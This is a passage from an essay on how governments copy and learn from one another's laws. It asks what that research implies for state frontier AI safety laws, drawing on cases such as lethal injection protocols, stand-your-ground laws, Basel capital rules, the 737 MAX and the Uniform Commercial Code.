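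The standard version of the method can mistake independent decisions for copying. Suppose Ohio adopts a policy in 1998 and Iowa adopts it in 2000 for reasons of its own. Iowa's policy is now closer to Ohio's, so the method counts Iowa as having copied Ohio. In *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, Boehmke (2009) showed mathematically and with simulated data that this error can lead researchers to severely overstate how much states copy one another. The correction is to count only cases in which the second state had an opportunity to copy the first.

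False followers probably distort Volden's main finding less than they would distort an estimate of the total amount of copying. They should appear behind successful and failing leaders alike, which would leave the difference between the two groups roughly intact. That would not hold if the successful states also tended to adopt early.

Applying the result to frontier AI is the greater difficulty. Insurance officials could see within a year or two whether more children had coverage, and they could compare many varied programs. Officials who regulate frontier models have three similar laws to compare, two of which have not yet taken effect, and the outcome they most want to prevent may never occur. Volden's study suggests that legislators will use clear evidence when they have it, but it gives no reason to think they will look for it or wait for it before they act.

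### Evidence and party

Even when evidence is clear, the officials who receive it already have political commitments. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) ran survey experiments with local policymakers across the United States. They described policies that other communities had tried on commercial zoning and home foreclosures, and asked whether the officials wanted to learn more. The policies were left-leaning, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones.

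Some officials also read that the policy had succeeded, or that Republicans had adopted it. Either detail made conservatives as interested as liberals who had received neither, with about two-thirds of them wanting to know more. *How do public officials learn about policy?* cites a separate study that found the same partisan pattern for a conservative policy. These results are encouraging, but asking to hear more in a survey carries none of the considerable political risk that can come with voting for an opponent's policy.

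The experiment suggests a timing problem for frontier AI policy. Hearing that a policy has worked can overcome a legislator's partisan bias, but nobody can yet tell a skeptical legislator that SB 53 has worked, so the legislator is left to consider who else has passed it.

DellaVigna and Kim found that this question has become much more important. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they measured whether the states that had were unusually similar to it. If 16 states have adopted a policy and five of them are among the 15 states closest to Utah, about as many as chance would produce, Utah scores close to 0 for geography. If ten of them are, Utah scores almost 1. They calculated similar scores for demographics, presidential voting and party control of state government.

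From the 1950s to the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy. Since 2000, geography has predicted adoption about as well as before, but party control has predicted it better. In the 2010s, a state where one party held the governorship and both chambers had almost twice the odds of adopting a policy if its score for party control was 1 instead of 0. That would raise a 5 percent chance of adoption in a given year to about 9 percent. For states with divided government, adoption by other divided states did not predict whether they would adopt a policy.

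Voters' opinions do not seem to account for this. When DellaVigna and Kim added measures of voters' policy views and of migration between states, the coefficient for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that since 1990, one party gaining full control of a state has raised the yearly chance of adopting policies that lean the party's way by about 2 percentage points, with no effect on neutral policies. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

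Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, illustrates the change. When it began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. The expansion under the Affordable Care Act offered states better terms, because the federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent after that. But Republican-leaning states adopted it later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

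DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of a hypothetical policy that California introduces. It spread mainly through the West under the adoption patterns of the 1990s, but under those of the 2010s it spread up the Pacific coast and to the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. SB 53 has followed the newer pattern so far. New York and Illinois are far from California, and Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states when they passed their laws.

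Three states are too few to settle the matter. DellaVigna and Kim left out any policy with fewer than five adopters or with adoptions spread over less than three years, so they would have excluded the frontier template on both counts. Some evidence also weighs against a purely partisan reading. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it, and one of the similar transparency bills was in Utah, a Republican state. The best sign that the template can cross party lines would be a Republican legislature enacting it.

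Partisan diffusion doesn't rule out learning. A Democratic governor might study results from other Democratic states because she trusts the people reporting them, or because those states' goals are closer to hers. DellaVigna and Kim sorted policies that economists had evaluated into effective and ineffective ones, and found that party had become a significant influence on the spread of both. Evidently, party can influence a policy's spread even when the policy has a good evaluation. But DellaVigna and Kim did not test whether effective policies spread further, so states may still be learning from each other's results.

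### Ignoring one's own results

Governments don't always act on evidence they produced themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. In a typical trial, the city sent the usual letter to one group of residents with unpaid traffic fines and a simpler letter to another, then compared how many people in each group paid.

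The cities had very good conditions for learning. The changes were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and the staff who would use the new letter had helped design it. Yet cities adopted the new version after only 27 percent of the trials. According to a policy brief with the same title (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024), cities adopted 10 of the 33 versions that had a clear positive effect and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or a negative one. Experts had expected a much larger gap, with adoption rates of 47 and 11 percent.

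Whether a city kept a new version depended most on whether it had already been sending a letter or email of that kind. Cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases where they had, but in only 6 of 52 where the trial had introduced a new communication. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to inertia, since changing the words of a monthly letter is easy, while setting up a new mailing takes money, staff and attention. They estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every version that worked.

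Research in Brazil is more encouraging. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn the results of studies. In one experiment, mayors who heard about a successful reminder letter to taxpayers became more likely to use one. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a larger effect in cities that already sent taxpayers some kind of letter, although they note that another explanation is possible.

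A law on frontier models is very different from a letter about traffic fines, and legislatures don't work like city departments. But inertia should matter at least as much when a change requires a vote, a budget and a negotiation with the industry. It would make states more likely to change existing duties than to add new ones. New York could revise its incident reporting form fairly easily, because it will have staff who receive the forms. But it would have to create an audit requirement from nothing, and it might not do so even if Illinois's audits exposed serious failures.

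### Who runs the laboratory?

In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue that describing states as the ones that innovate, copy or learn gives them too much credit. States have little money to spend on experiments, officials may gain nothing personally from running them, and each state can wait for another to bear the cost, a problem that economists have modeled formally. Tyler and Gerken argue that states innovate anyway because most of the work of innovating is done by coordinated networks of interest groups, activists and funders, which they call "the real laboratories of democracy today". These networks give politicians reasons to support their policies and enlist the federal government to change the conditions in which states act.

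The history of the frontier laws supports much of this. Advocacy groups that sponsored SB 1047 later sponsored SB 53, and a few experts advised governments in both California and Europe. The audit requirement, which failed in California and New York before Illinois enacted it, is a good example of what a network can contribute, because Illinois legislators probably did not work out an audit regime by themselves in the sixteen days they spent on the bill.

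Networks supplied most of the options, but elected officials also shaped them, and governors had a large say in which ones became law. Newsom and Hochul each blocked or rewrote stricter rules that their legislatures had passed. Illinois kept the audit requirement despite concerns from Anthropic and Secure AI, although a simple version of the theory predicts that those two organizations would get their way.

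The theory fits less well once a law is in force. An experiment includes observing the results, and for frontier AI the most useful observations are in incident reports and confidential risk summaries, which go only to the state. Officials can read these documents but lack the advocates' staff and view across several states, so neither group can carry out the whole experiment under the current laws.

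*Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) notes that influential officials, activists and business people can carry policy lessons across state lines. Their motives probably affect which lessons they share. A group that spent two years on a bill has little reason to announce that the law does nothing, while a company that has to comply with it has a strong reason to say so. Rivalry between networks could bring out evidence both for and against a law, provided that someone without a stake can check the claims.

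Tyler and Gerken conclude that courts should set fair rules for competition between networks instead of protecting the autonomy of states, and they apply this to federal preemption, among other areas. On that view, the main objection to a federal law that overrode the states would be that it shut out one side's ideas. This seems right for getting ideas proposed. But for learning how they work in practice, it matters a good deal that some government puts the losing side's idea into force, which a network cannot do by itself.

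### What adoption dates leave out

Most of this research starts from a list of policies and the years states adopted them. The main database that DellaVigna and Kim used gives each policy a one-line description and records adoption only as yes or no. It doesn't include the text of the law or later repeals. Such a database would show a "yes" for frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois, but would omit the audit requirement, which is the most informative difference between them.

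Two more states could enact the template in 2028. In one, legislative staff might spend six months studying the incident summaries, interview the officials who wrote them and conclude that 72 hours is a workable deadline. In the other, a legislator might copy New York's law and change the state's name. The database would have identical entries for both states. It would also have identical entries for a state that studied the template and rejected it and a state that never heard of it.

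Gilardi (2016) notes that diffusion researchers generally care more about the process than the outcome. Convergence may be a reason to look for diffusion, but it isn't evidence of how the laws became similar. DellaVigna and Kim likewise acknowledge that their results for the earlier decades can't distinguish between learning, competition and shared preferences, because all three predict that similar states will adopt similar policies.

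Researchers have made progress when they had evidence besides adoption dates. Volden knew which insurance programs had succeeded. In *Disentangling Diffusion*, Boehmke and Witmer compared states' first and later agreements allowing Native American tribes to run casinos. They reasoned that a state might learn from others before its first agreement but could rely on its own experience after that, while competition for gamblers would continue to influence its decisions. Their results matched both predictions.

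Frontier AI will soon offer a comparable opportunity. California's first summary of incidents is due in January 2027, so researchers can compare bills written before and after it. If the summary showed that companies were regularly confused about what counts as a critical safety incident, a legislature that was learning would change the definition instead of copying it. This test could mislead, because a lobbyist might ask for the same change for other reasons, and a legislature might keep the definition after judging the evidence too thin. Committee records and interviews would help distinguish these cases.

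Shared wording, like that of the three frontier laws, is better evidence of a direct link than adoption dates are, but it doesn't show why the second legislature chose the same wording. A state that had watched a law for ten years and found that it worked would have good reason to copy it word for word.

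## What happened when many governments adopted the same text?

American legislators rarely wait ten years before copying a law. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of model legislation, which is bill text that an outside body drafts for many legislatures to adopt. A computer program compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from the 50 states and Congress. Reporters at the two newspapers found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

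Ten thousand is only about 1 percent of the bills the program examined. But the method misses a lot of borrowing, because it detects only text that closely matches a model the reporters already had. It would not have counted Illinois's borrowing from SB 53, for example, since SB 53 was another state's law. In a separate search for identical phrases, the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands of bills that shared language.

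The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 did not know where the text came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn he had put his name to 72 such bills. Members of his chamber recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and author.

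A law could be widely adopted and still do little. The conservative Goldwater Institute promoted "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill patients take drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved. Forty-one states passed one, and Congress followed in 2018. But about 1,000 patients a year were already getting such drugs through an FDA program that approved more than 90 percent of requests.

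Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, asked which legislatures copy most. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and compared each new law with the earlier law it most resembled. Their measure, cosine similarity, is based on how often each word appears in two texts, and ranges from 0 (no words in common) to 100 (the same words in the same proportions). Suppose one text contains "audit" three times and "report" four times, and the other has these counts reversed. The score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, or 96 on the 100-point scale, where each 5 is the square root of 3² + 4². Word order doesn't affect the score, so two laws on the same subject will score well above zero even if nobody copied.

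Less professional legislatures, meaning those with fewer staff, shorter sessions and lower pay, copied more. The model predicted that a law in New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature, would score about 21 points higher than one in California, which has the most. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points. Low staff spending looked like the main reason, but that result did not hold in a statistical test with weaker assumptions.

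New York and Illinois both borrowed heavily from SB 53, although on this evidence we would expect them to copy relatively little. New York's legislature has no limit on its sessions, and Hansen and colleagues rate Illinois's as fairly professional. A well-staffed legislature can still be short of time for a particular bill, as Illinois's was. If the frontier template reaches states with small, part-time legislatures, they will probably copy even more of it.

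Copying sometimes carries over plain mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative legislators and companies. A careful reader can catch this kind of error, or the undefined "large frontier model" in New York's and Illinois's laws. Indiana's legislators made a subtler mistake when they combined provisions from other places in a religious freedom law. They realized only after passing it that businesses could use the combination to discriminate against gay customers, and they quickly amended it.

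Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell studied whether copying makes laws less effective more generally, using three policies that nearly every state has adopted: rules against school bullying, bans on youth vaping and a model law to increase organ donation. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that copying reduced success by about 12 percent, as measured by federal surveys and donor registrations. Jansa thought that a copied law was still better than none. He suggested that legislators who negotiate their own text discover implementation problems and win over the people who will have to carry out the law. His explanation is plausible, but the legislatures that copy most also tend to have the fewest resources, and their states may have less money to enforce any law, copied or original.

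A 12 percent loss is small enough to accept if copying saves time and gives people in different states the same rules. The greater danger is that one serious error spreads to many places before anyone notices it.

### A protocol from a legal pad

In 1977, Oklahoma became the first state to adopt lethal injection. Its electric chair was broken, and legislators wanted a cheaper and more humane method. *The Lethal Injection Quandary* (Denno, 2007) traces how they chose the drugs. Bill Wiseman, a state representative, first asked the state medical association for help, but it refused to get involved. He then asked the state's chief medical examiner, Jay Chapman, who warned that he knew about dead bodies but was "not an expert in getting them that way". Chapman dictated a sentence calling for a fast-acting anesthetic and a drug that causes paralysis, and Wiseman wrote it on a legal pad.

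In 1981 Chapman added a third drug, which stops the heart. When the interviewers for Human Rights Watch's *Development of Lethal Injection Protocols* asked him why, he replied, "Why not?" He also told them that he had done no research.

Better evidence was available. A New York commission had considered lethal injection in 1888 and rejected it. A British royal commission spent five years studying the country's death penalty process and took evidence on lethal injection from doctors' organizations. It concluded in 1953 that nobody could be reasonably certain of carrying out lethal injections quickly and painlessly. Denno found that American legislators never mentioned either inquiry in their debates.

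Texas adopted lethal injection one day after Oklahoma. By 2007, 36 states had protocols that used Chapman's three drugs. "I guess they just blindly followed it," Chapman said later, according to the History News Network.

Officials often took other states' use of the lethal injection protocol as proof that it worked. Washington State's corrections department called Texas and Missouri "the best and tested source of information", and a former Colorado warden remembered the Texas and Oklahoma protocols as "time-honored". In Tennessee, a member of the committee in charge wrote a memorandum about other states' problems with lethal injection, but the warden still based the protocol entirely on information from Indiana and Texas. Although Texas had carried out many executions, visitors from Louisiana could not learn from a warden there whether prisoners had suffered, because he told them that all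 he cared about was that the prisoner ended up dead.

The combination of drugs could make a failed execution look peaceful. If the anesthetic failed, the prisoner could be awake and in severe pain from the third drug, while the second kept him from moving or crying out. Secrecy made the problem worse. Human Rights Watch knew of only one state, New Jersey, that had ever invited public comment on its protocol. Louisiana had no written protocol for nine years and executed seven people in that time.

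Some executions went visibly wrong, beginning with the first, in Texas in 1982, but states continued to adopt the method. The most thorough examination of the protocol came in 2006, when Michael Morales, a California prisoner, challenged it in court. Judge Jeremy Fogel held five days of hearings, including one at San Quentin prison. The evidence suggested that six of the eleven prisoners California had executed by injection might have been conscious. That December, Fogel ruled that the protocol, as California carried it out, violated the Constitution. The ruling came twenty-nine years after Oklahoma's law, although Chapman had told a newspaper in 1977 that a badly given injection might leave a prisoner alive and in severe pain.

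Copying was not the only cause. Fogel also criticized California for careless screening and training of staff, poor records and a dark, cramped execution facility. In 2008 the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's similar protocol in *Baze v. Rees*. But the way the protocol spread is hard to defend, because any of these states could have commissioned a proper medical review, and each relied on others that had not.

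The states could learn from differences between their protocols only if someone recorded the results. The protocols already differed in some ways. Texas used more than twice as much anesthetic as other states because, according to its prison pharmacist, the only vial on hand for the first execution was a large one. This was a natural experiment of a sort, but the states learned nothing from it because nobody was recording the outcome that mattered.

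The shared protocol later exposed states to a drug shortage, a problem unrelated to its medical merits. Fordham Law News' *Experts Weigh In on Use of Paralytic Drug in Executions* (2017) reports that states used similar protocols until 2009, but many manufacturers then stopped making and selling the drugs. Because the states depended on the same few drugs, they faced the shortage together.

### Florida's self-defense law

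English common law required people outside the home to retreat, if they safely could, before using deadly force in self-defense. Florida's "stand-your-ground" law of 2005 removed this duty in public places. According to *NRA Presents ALEC Model Legislation in Grapevine, Texas* (2005), a notice from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, Marion Hammer presented the text to ALEC that summer, and ALEC's criminal justice task force unanimously adopted it as a model.

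*Super Interest Groups and the Diffusion of Stand Your Ground Laws* (DeMora, Collingwood and Ninci, 2019) compared ALEC's model bill with 131 bills that state legislators introduced from 2005 to 2017. About a quarter of the bills took at least 30 percent of their text from the model. One West Virginia bill was about 80 percent identical to it, and Kentucky's 2006 law shared some 700 words with it. An LSE article (2015) reports that, on two issues, legislators also tended to start from interest groups' models instead of other states' experiments.

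This resembles the spread of lethal injection, except that police and coroners routinely count homicides, and states adopted the law at different times or not at all. Economists could therefore estimate the law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the homicide rate rises from 5.0 to 5.3 per 100,000 people in states that adopt the law, while it falls from 5.0 to 4.9 in states that don't. The estimated effect is an increase of 0.4, which is the 0.3 rise plus the 0.1 fall that the adopting states would presumably have seen without the law.

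Cheng and Hoekstra (2013), in *Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?*, applied this method to 21 states that expanded their self-defense laws between 2000 and 2010, comparing them mainly with other states in the same region. Homicides rose by 8 percent, or about 600 more a year across the adopting states. Burglary, robbery and aggravated assault did not fall, so there was no sign of deterrence. Coincidence is a less likely explanation because the two groups of states had not been diverging before the laws passed, and because the laws had no effect on car theft, which they should not have influenced.

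A later study, *Analysis of “Stand Your Ground” Self-defense Laws and Statewide Rates of Homicides* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022), reached almost the same figure with different data. It used monthly death records from 1999 to 2017 for 23 states with the laws and 18 without. It estimated a 7.8 percent rise in homicides and found no change in suicides, which it used as a check. Another event could explain the result only if it raised homicides in each of the 23 states just as that state's law took effect, but not in the other 18.

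Because the laws were similar, researchers could pool many states and detect an effect too small to see clearly in one. Pooling also kept them from generalizing from Florida. Studies of that state alone had found increases in homicide of 24 to 27 percent, and a legislature relying on them would have badly overestimated the average effect. When Degli Esposti and colleagues looked at each state separately, they found increases of 16 percent or more in Florida and four other states, but no significant change in several others, including Texas, Arizona and Michigan. This variation suggests that similarly worded laws can have quite different results in different states, so a good result in one state is weaker evidence for copying its law than it might seem.

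But the similarity also limited what researchers could learn. All 21 laws in Cheng and Hoekstra's study removed the duty to retreat in at least some places outside the home. Seventeen removed it wherever a person had a right to be, 18 protected people from civil lawsuits, and 13 required courts to presume that a person who used force had a reasonable fear. Because these clauses so often appeared together, Cheng and Hoekstra did not try to separate their effects. If states had mixed the clauses more freely, researchers might now know whether a narrower law could protect people who defend themselves without increasing deaths.

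It probably helped researchers more that states adopted the law at different times than that they shared its wording. If Congress had imposed Florida's text on every state on the same day, researchers would have had no states without the law to use for comparison, and a nationwide rise in homicides could have had many other causes.

Studies disagree about the effects of such laws. The economist John Lott reported that they reduced murder, and some other nationwide studies found no effect. The research organization RAND reviewed the literature as part of a ten-year project on gun policy, and its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023) reports supportive evidence that stand-your-ground laws increase firearm violence. The final edition of the review, which examined 18 types of gun policy, covered 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND 2026). Arnold Ventures,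 a private funder, supported this work. The states that passed the laws did not have to evaluate them, and without outside money they might have had no such review to consult.

Legislatures have done little in response to these results. No state had repealed its stand-your-ground law by February 2021, according to WVTF's *Florida lawmakers debate to repeal infamous stand your ground law* (2021), and two more states passed one early that year. Stateline's *Stand-your-ground laws linked to higher homicide rates, new report finds* (2025) counts at least 35 states with such laws under a broad definition.

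That is not necessarily a failure to learn. Cheng and Hoekstra saw the laws' main purpose as giving potential victims more legal protection, and a legislator could accept the 8 percent estimate and still value that protection more. But some supporters also argued that the laws would deter crime, and the evidence for that factual claim is poor. Legislators who kept using that argument after 2013 had either not read the research or not believed it.

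### The weight of a mortgage

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, published its first international capital standard in 1988, and more than a hundred countries eventually based their rules on it. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mostly its shareholders' money. The standard required banks to have capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, with each type of asset weighted by its supposed risk.

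A company loan had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank with $100 million in such loans needed $8 million in capital. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, which reduced the requirement to $4 million. In 2001 US regulators gave top-rated securities backed by mortgages a weight of 20 percent, so $100 million of those needed only $1.6 million. Banks therefore had good reason to hold the securities instead of the mortgages. When American house prices fell, many of the securities turned out to be much riskier than their ratings implied.

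The law professor Roberta Romano argues that harmonization made this kind of error more dangerous. Finance changes quickly, and regulators cannot be sure which rules will work. If every country uses the same weights, banks everywhere have a reason to buy the same assets, and a mistake in one weight can weaken all of them at once. When many governments rely on the same rule in this way, they create a regulatory monoculture. Romano would let countries depart from the Basel rules, subject to international review of whether a departure endangered the wider system.

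Critics of this account reply that other causes of the 2008 crisis mattered more. Lenders made bad loans, rating agencies misjudged them, and many firms financed long-term assets with borrowing they had to renew every few days or weeks. Some of the worst-hit firms, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were not ordinary commercial banks. Canada's banks also followed Basel rules, and none failed.

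The critics are probably right about the crisis as a whole, but Romano's argument still explains part of it. Uniform risk weights let banks in many countries hold little capital against securities backed by bad mortgages, although the weights did not make anyone write those mortgages. The Canadian case is also a weaker objection than it looks. Canada limited a bank's total assets to roughly 20 times its capital, whatever their risk weights, so an error in the weights could do less damage there.

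Canada had other advantages, including more cautious mortgage lending, so its success does not prove that the limit worked. But it gave regulators an alternative to look at. The shared international rule was a minimum, so countries could learn from others that had gone beyond it. Still, it took more than twenty years and a global crisis before the Basel Committee added a similar limit to the international standard in 2010.

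### One aircraft, one certificate

Governments can also rely on the same decision without adopting the same law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and aviation authorities elsewhere relied heavily on its findings, as international agreements encourage them to do. This is usually sensible, since few countries have the staff to examine a new airliner from scratch and dozens of full examinations would repeat much of the same work.

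The aircraft had a new system, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots about what a faulty sensor could do. It let the aircraft keep flying even though its own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people.

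This time other authorities acted before the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA still said it saw no reason to. The FAA grounded it on March 13. The European regulator then reviewed the design itself and approved the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, with slightly different conditions. For example, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that might distract them.

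The burden of independent review after the crashes seems small compared with the damage done by relying on the FAA. But more reviewers might not have caught the flaw in 2017. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA itself had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had spread the relevant information across separate documents and groups of officials. European reviewers working from the same documents might have missed the problem too. Reviewers need their own access to tests and engineers to find an error that the manufacturer has overlooked or played down.

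### The code with an editorial board

Banks, merchants and lenders in the United States have used nearly the same commercial law for decades without a comparable disaster. That law, the Uniform Commercial Code, covers sales of goods, checks, secured loans and similar transactions. Two private bodies of legal experts, the American Law Institute and the Uniform Law Commission, published it in 1952, and Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953.

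New York was more cautious. It asked its Law Revision Commission to study the Code. The commission held hearings, examined the text closely, and concluded in 1956 that the Code needed substantial revision. The drafters rewrote it, accepting many of the commission's suggestions. By the late 1960s every state except Louisiana had adopted the Code. The other states were still copying, but they copied a version revised in response to New York's review.

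In 1961 the two sponsoring bodies created a Permanent Editorial Board to keep the Code under review. States had already begun to amend the text themselves, and over the decade they made hundreds of changes to Article 9, which governs loans secured by property. The drafters could treat these changes as evidence of where the text was unclear or unpopular, and they published a new version of the article in 1972. In 1989 the sponsors recommended repealing Article 6, which required anyone buying most of a merchant's stock to notify the merchant's creditors. They had decided the rule was no longer worth the trouble, and most states agreed.

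Having a permanent body to maintain a shared text does not guarantee that governments will adopt its revisions. The sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code spent more than a decade revising Article 2, which covers sales, and published the changes in 2003. No state adopted them, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011. Businesses had objected to parts of the revision, but uniformity was probably also an obstacle, because the first state to adopt the new text would have had a different sales law from all the others.

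Mistakes in commercial law are also easier to find and usually less harmful. Merchants and banks go to court often, so a badly written clause soon leads to disputes that judges explain in public. Most mistakes cost money rather than lives, and the parties can often avoid a bad rule by writing a different term into their contract. The board's success is good evidence for giving a shared text an institution to maintain it, but weaker evidence that such an institution could find errors in a law whose failures are rare or secret.

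### Why some errors took decades to find

The table compares how long each problem took to come to light. The dates are approximate, because people had often raised warnings earlier.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | A state commission's review | 4 years (1952–1956) |
| 737 MAX | Two crashes | 2 years (2017–2019) |
| Stand-your-ground laws | Comparison of states with and without the laws | 8 years (2005–2013) |
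| Basel risk weights | A financial crisis | About 20 years (1988–2008) |
| Lethal injection | Evidence in a prisoner's lawsuit | 29 years (1977–2006) |

The visibility of failure explains much of this. Nobody can overlook an airliner crash, and homicides appear in official statistics, but a paralyzed prisoner cannot show pain. The Basel case shows that a visible failure can still come too late to be useful. A flawed risk weight did little obvious harm while house prices rose, and each calm year made the rule look better. Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so years without one could similarly make flawed laws look effective.

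Outsiders who could demand information also mattered. Fogel could inspect the execution chamber and read the logs, and New York's commission could hold hearings on the Code. The prison officials who copied Texas had only what their colleagues there told them. States may therefore learn more from one serious review than from thirty adoptions, as long as the reviewers have access to the facts and the other states consider what they find.

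Legislators do pay attention to some outside judgments. Hinkle (2016), in *How states learn from the success or failure of other states' laws*, found that after the Supreme Court upholds a state's law, another state is 27 percent more likely to adopt the same type of law. This is a form of learning, but it is about whether a law will survive in court, and a constitutional law can still have no useful effect.

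Shared text was most informative when some governments declined to adopt it or added their own provisions. Because some states kept the duty to retreat, researchers could measure the effect of removing it, and Canada's extra limit gave bank regulators a different design to consider. Lethal injection offered no such comparison because almost every state with the death penalty used the same three drugs, and the other states had no protocol.

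Finding an error did not ensure that anyone corrected it. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days because they had the authority and strong reasons to use it. The Code's sponsors could propose an amendment, but they needed dozens of legislatures to pass it. Nobody was responsible for reconsidering the stand-your-ground model once the homicide studies appeared, so each legislature could keep its law without making a decision.

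The frontier AI laws were prepared more carefully than the lethal injection laws. Before passing SB 53, California commissioned an expert report, which New York and Illinois could also read. But no state had such a law when the experts wrote it, so they could judge only the reasoning behind one. New York and Illinois then adopted most of California's text relying on that reasoning, much as later states adopted the Code after New York's review. They will resemble the states that copied Texas only if they keep citing one another's laws as proof of success without checking the results.

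## How much variety do models of experimentation recommend?

Governments that share a rule can't compare it with an alternative until one of them departs from it, as Canada did with its extra limit on bank assets. But a state that designs its own frontier AI law spends money and staff time, and may end up with a worse law than the one it could have copied. Economists, organization theorists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this trade-off. Their models concern welfare programs, companies and scientists, so the results apply to frontier AI only where the models' assumptions hold there too.

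*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the use and refinement of known ones. An organization that only explores runs experiments without benefiting from them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre practice. March expected organizations to drift toward exploitation because its rewards are quicker and more certain. A legislature that copies SB 53 has a law this session, whereas one that tests a new duty might learn something in three years, when the sponsors may have left office.

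March simulated an organization of 50 members trying to learn 30 facts, each with two possible values. The organization had a code of official beliefs. Members gradually adopted the code's beliefs, and the code changed to match the majority view among members whose beliefs were more accurate. Eventually everyone held the same beliefs, whether or not they were true. The organization's final beliefs were most accurate when the code changed quickly but members adopted it slowly. Members who conformed quickly were better informed at first, but they soon stopped disagreeing with the code, and it could improve only through disagreement.

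A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a group that all learned at the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the extra knowledge and the fast ones got most of the benefit, so no member had a reason to choose to learn slowly. If the states are the members and the template is the code, Illinois is the slow learner on audits. It has the trouble of running them, and California and New York can read the results without that trouble.

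The outcome was worse when March let the world change, giving each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period. Once all the members agreed, nobody could correct an outdated belief, and the organization's accuracy fell to the level of guesswork. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period prevented this, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. This is probably March's most relevant result for the template, because frontier AI changes quickly and a number such as the 10^26 threshold could easily go out of date.

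However, learning is easier in the simulation than it would be for states. The simulation updates the code from members who are closer to the truth, whom the computer can identify, but nobody can yet rank California's, New York's and Illinois's laws in that way.

### Letting another state go first

Suppose three states each use a rule worth 0.6 a year to them. An untried rule is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8 a year, and its value will be the same in every state. Its expected value is 0.5, so a state that tries it for a year expects to lose 0.1. At the end of the year, all three states know its value. If it is worth 0.8, each can adopt it and gain 0.2 in the next year. If it is worth 0.2, they all use the old rule and gain nothing. Each state's expected gain in the next year is therefore 0.1.

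| | Trial year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that runs the trial | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the other two states | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| All three together | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The state that runs the trial only breaks even. If the trial also does it political harm of 0.05, perhaps through a fight with the industry, the state expects to lose 0.05 and will not go ahead, although the three states together would still gain 0.15. Any political harm below 0.2 stops a trial that would benefit the group. Economists call this free-riding, since each state hopes to use the results of another state's trial.

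States have more reason to experiment when the evidence stays useful for longer. If they could use the result for five years instead of one, the first state would expect to gain 0.5 for an outlay of 0.1, and would accept political damage of up to 0.4. Each state would still prefer that another went first, but more of the good trials would be run. Evidence about frontier AI rules may not stay useful that long, because the models and the ways companies test them keep changing.

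Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, pioneered the formal study of this problem by modeling politicians who want to stay in office. Worry about reelection is one source of the political cost in the example, and there is evidence that it affects real decisions. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann (2018), in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, studied US welfare policy before and after the 1996 reform. Before the reform, states needed a federal waiver to depart from the national welfare rules, and all but five applied for at least one. Among governors who could run again, those with strong electoral support experimented less, because they had more to lose if an experiment failed. A rise in support from the 25th to the 75th percentile cut experimentation by 17 percent. Governors who could not run again experimented more.

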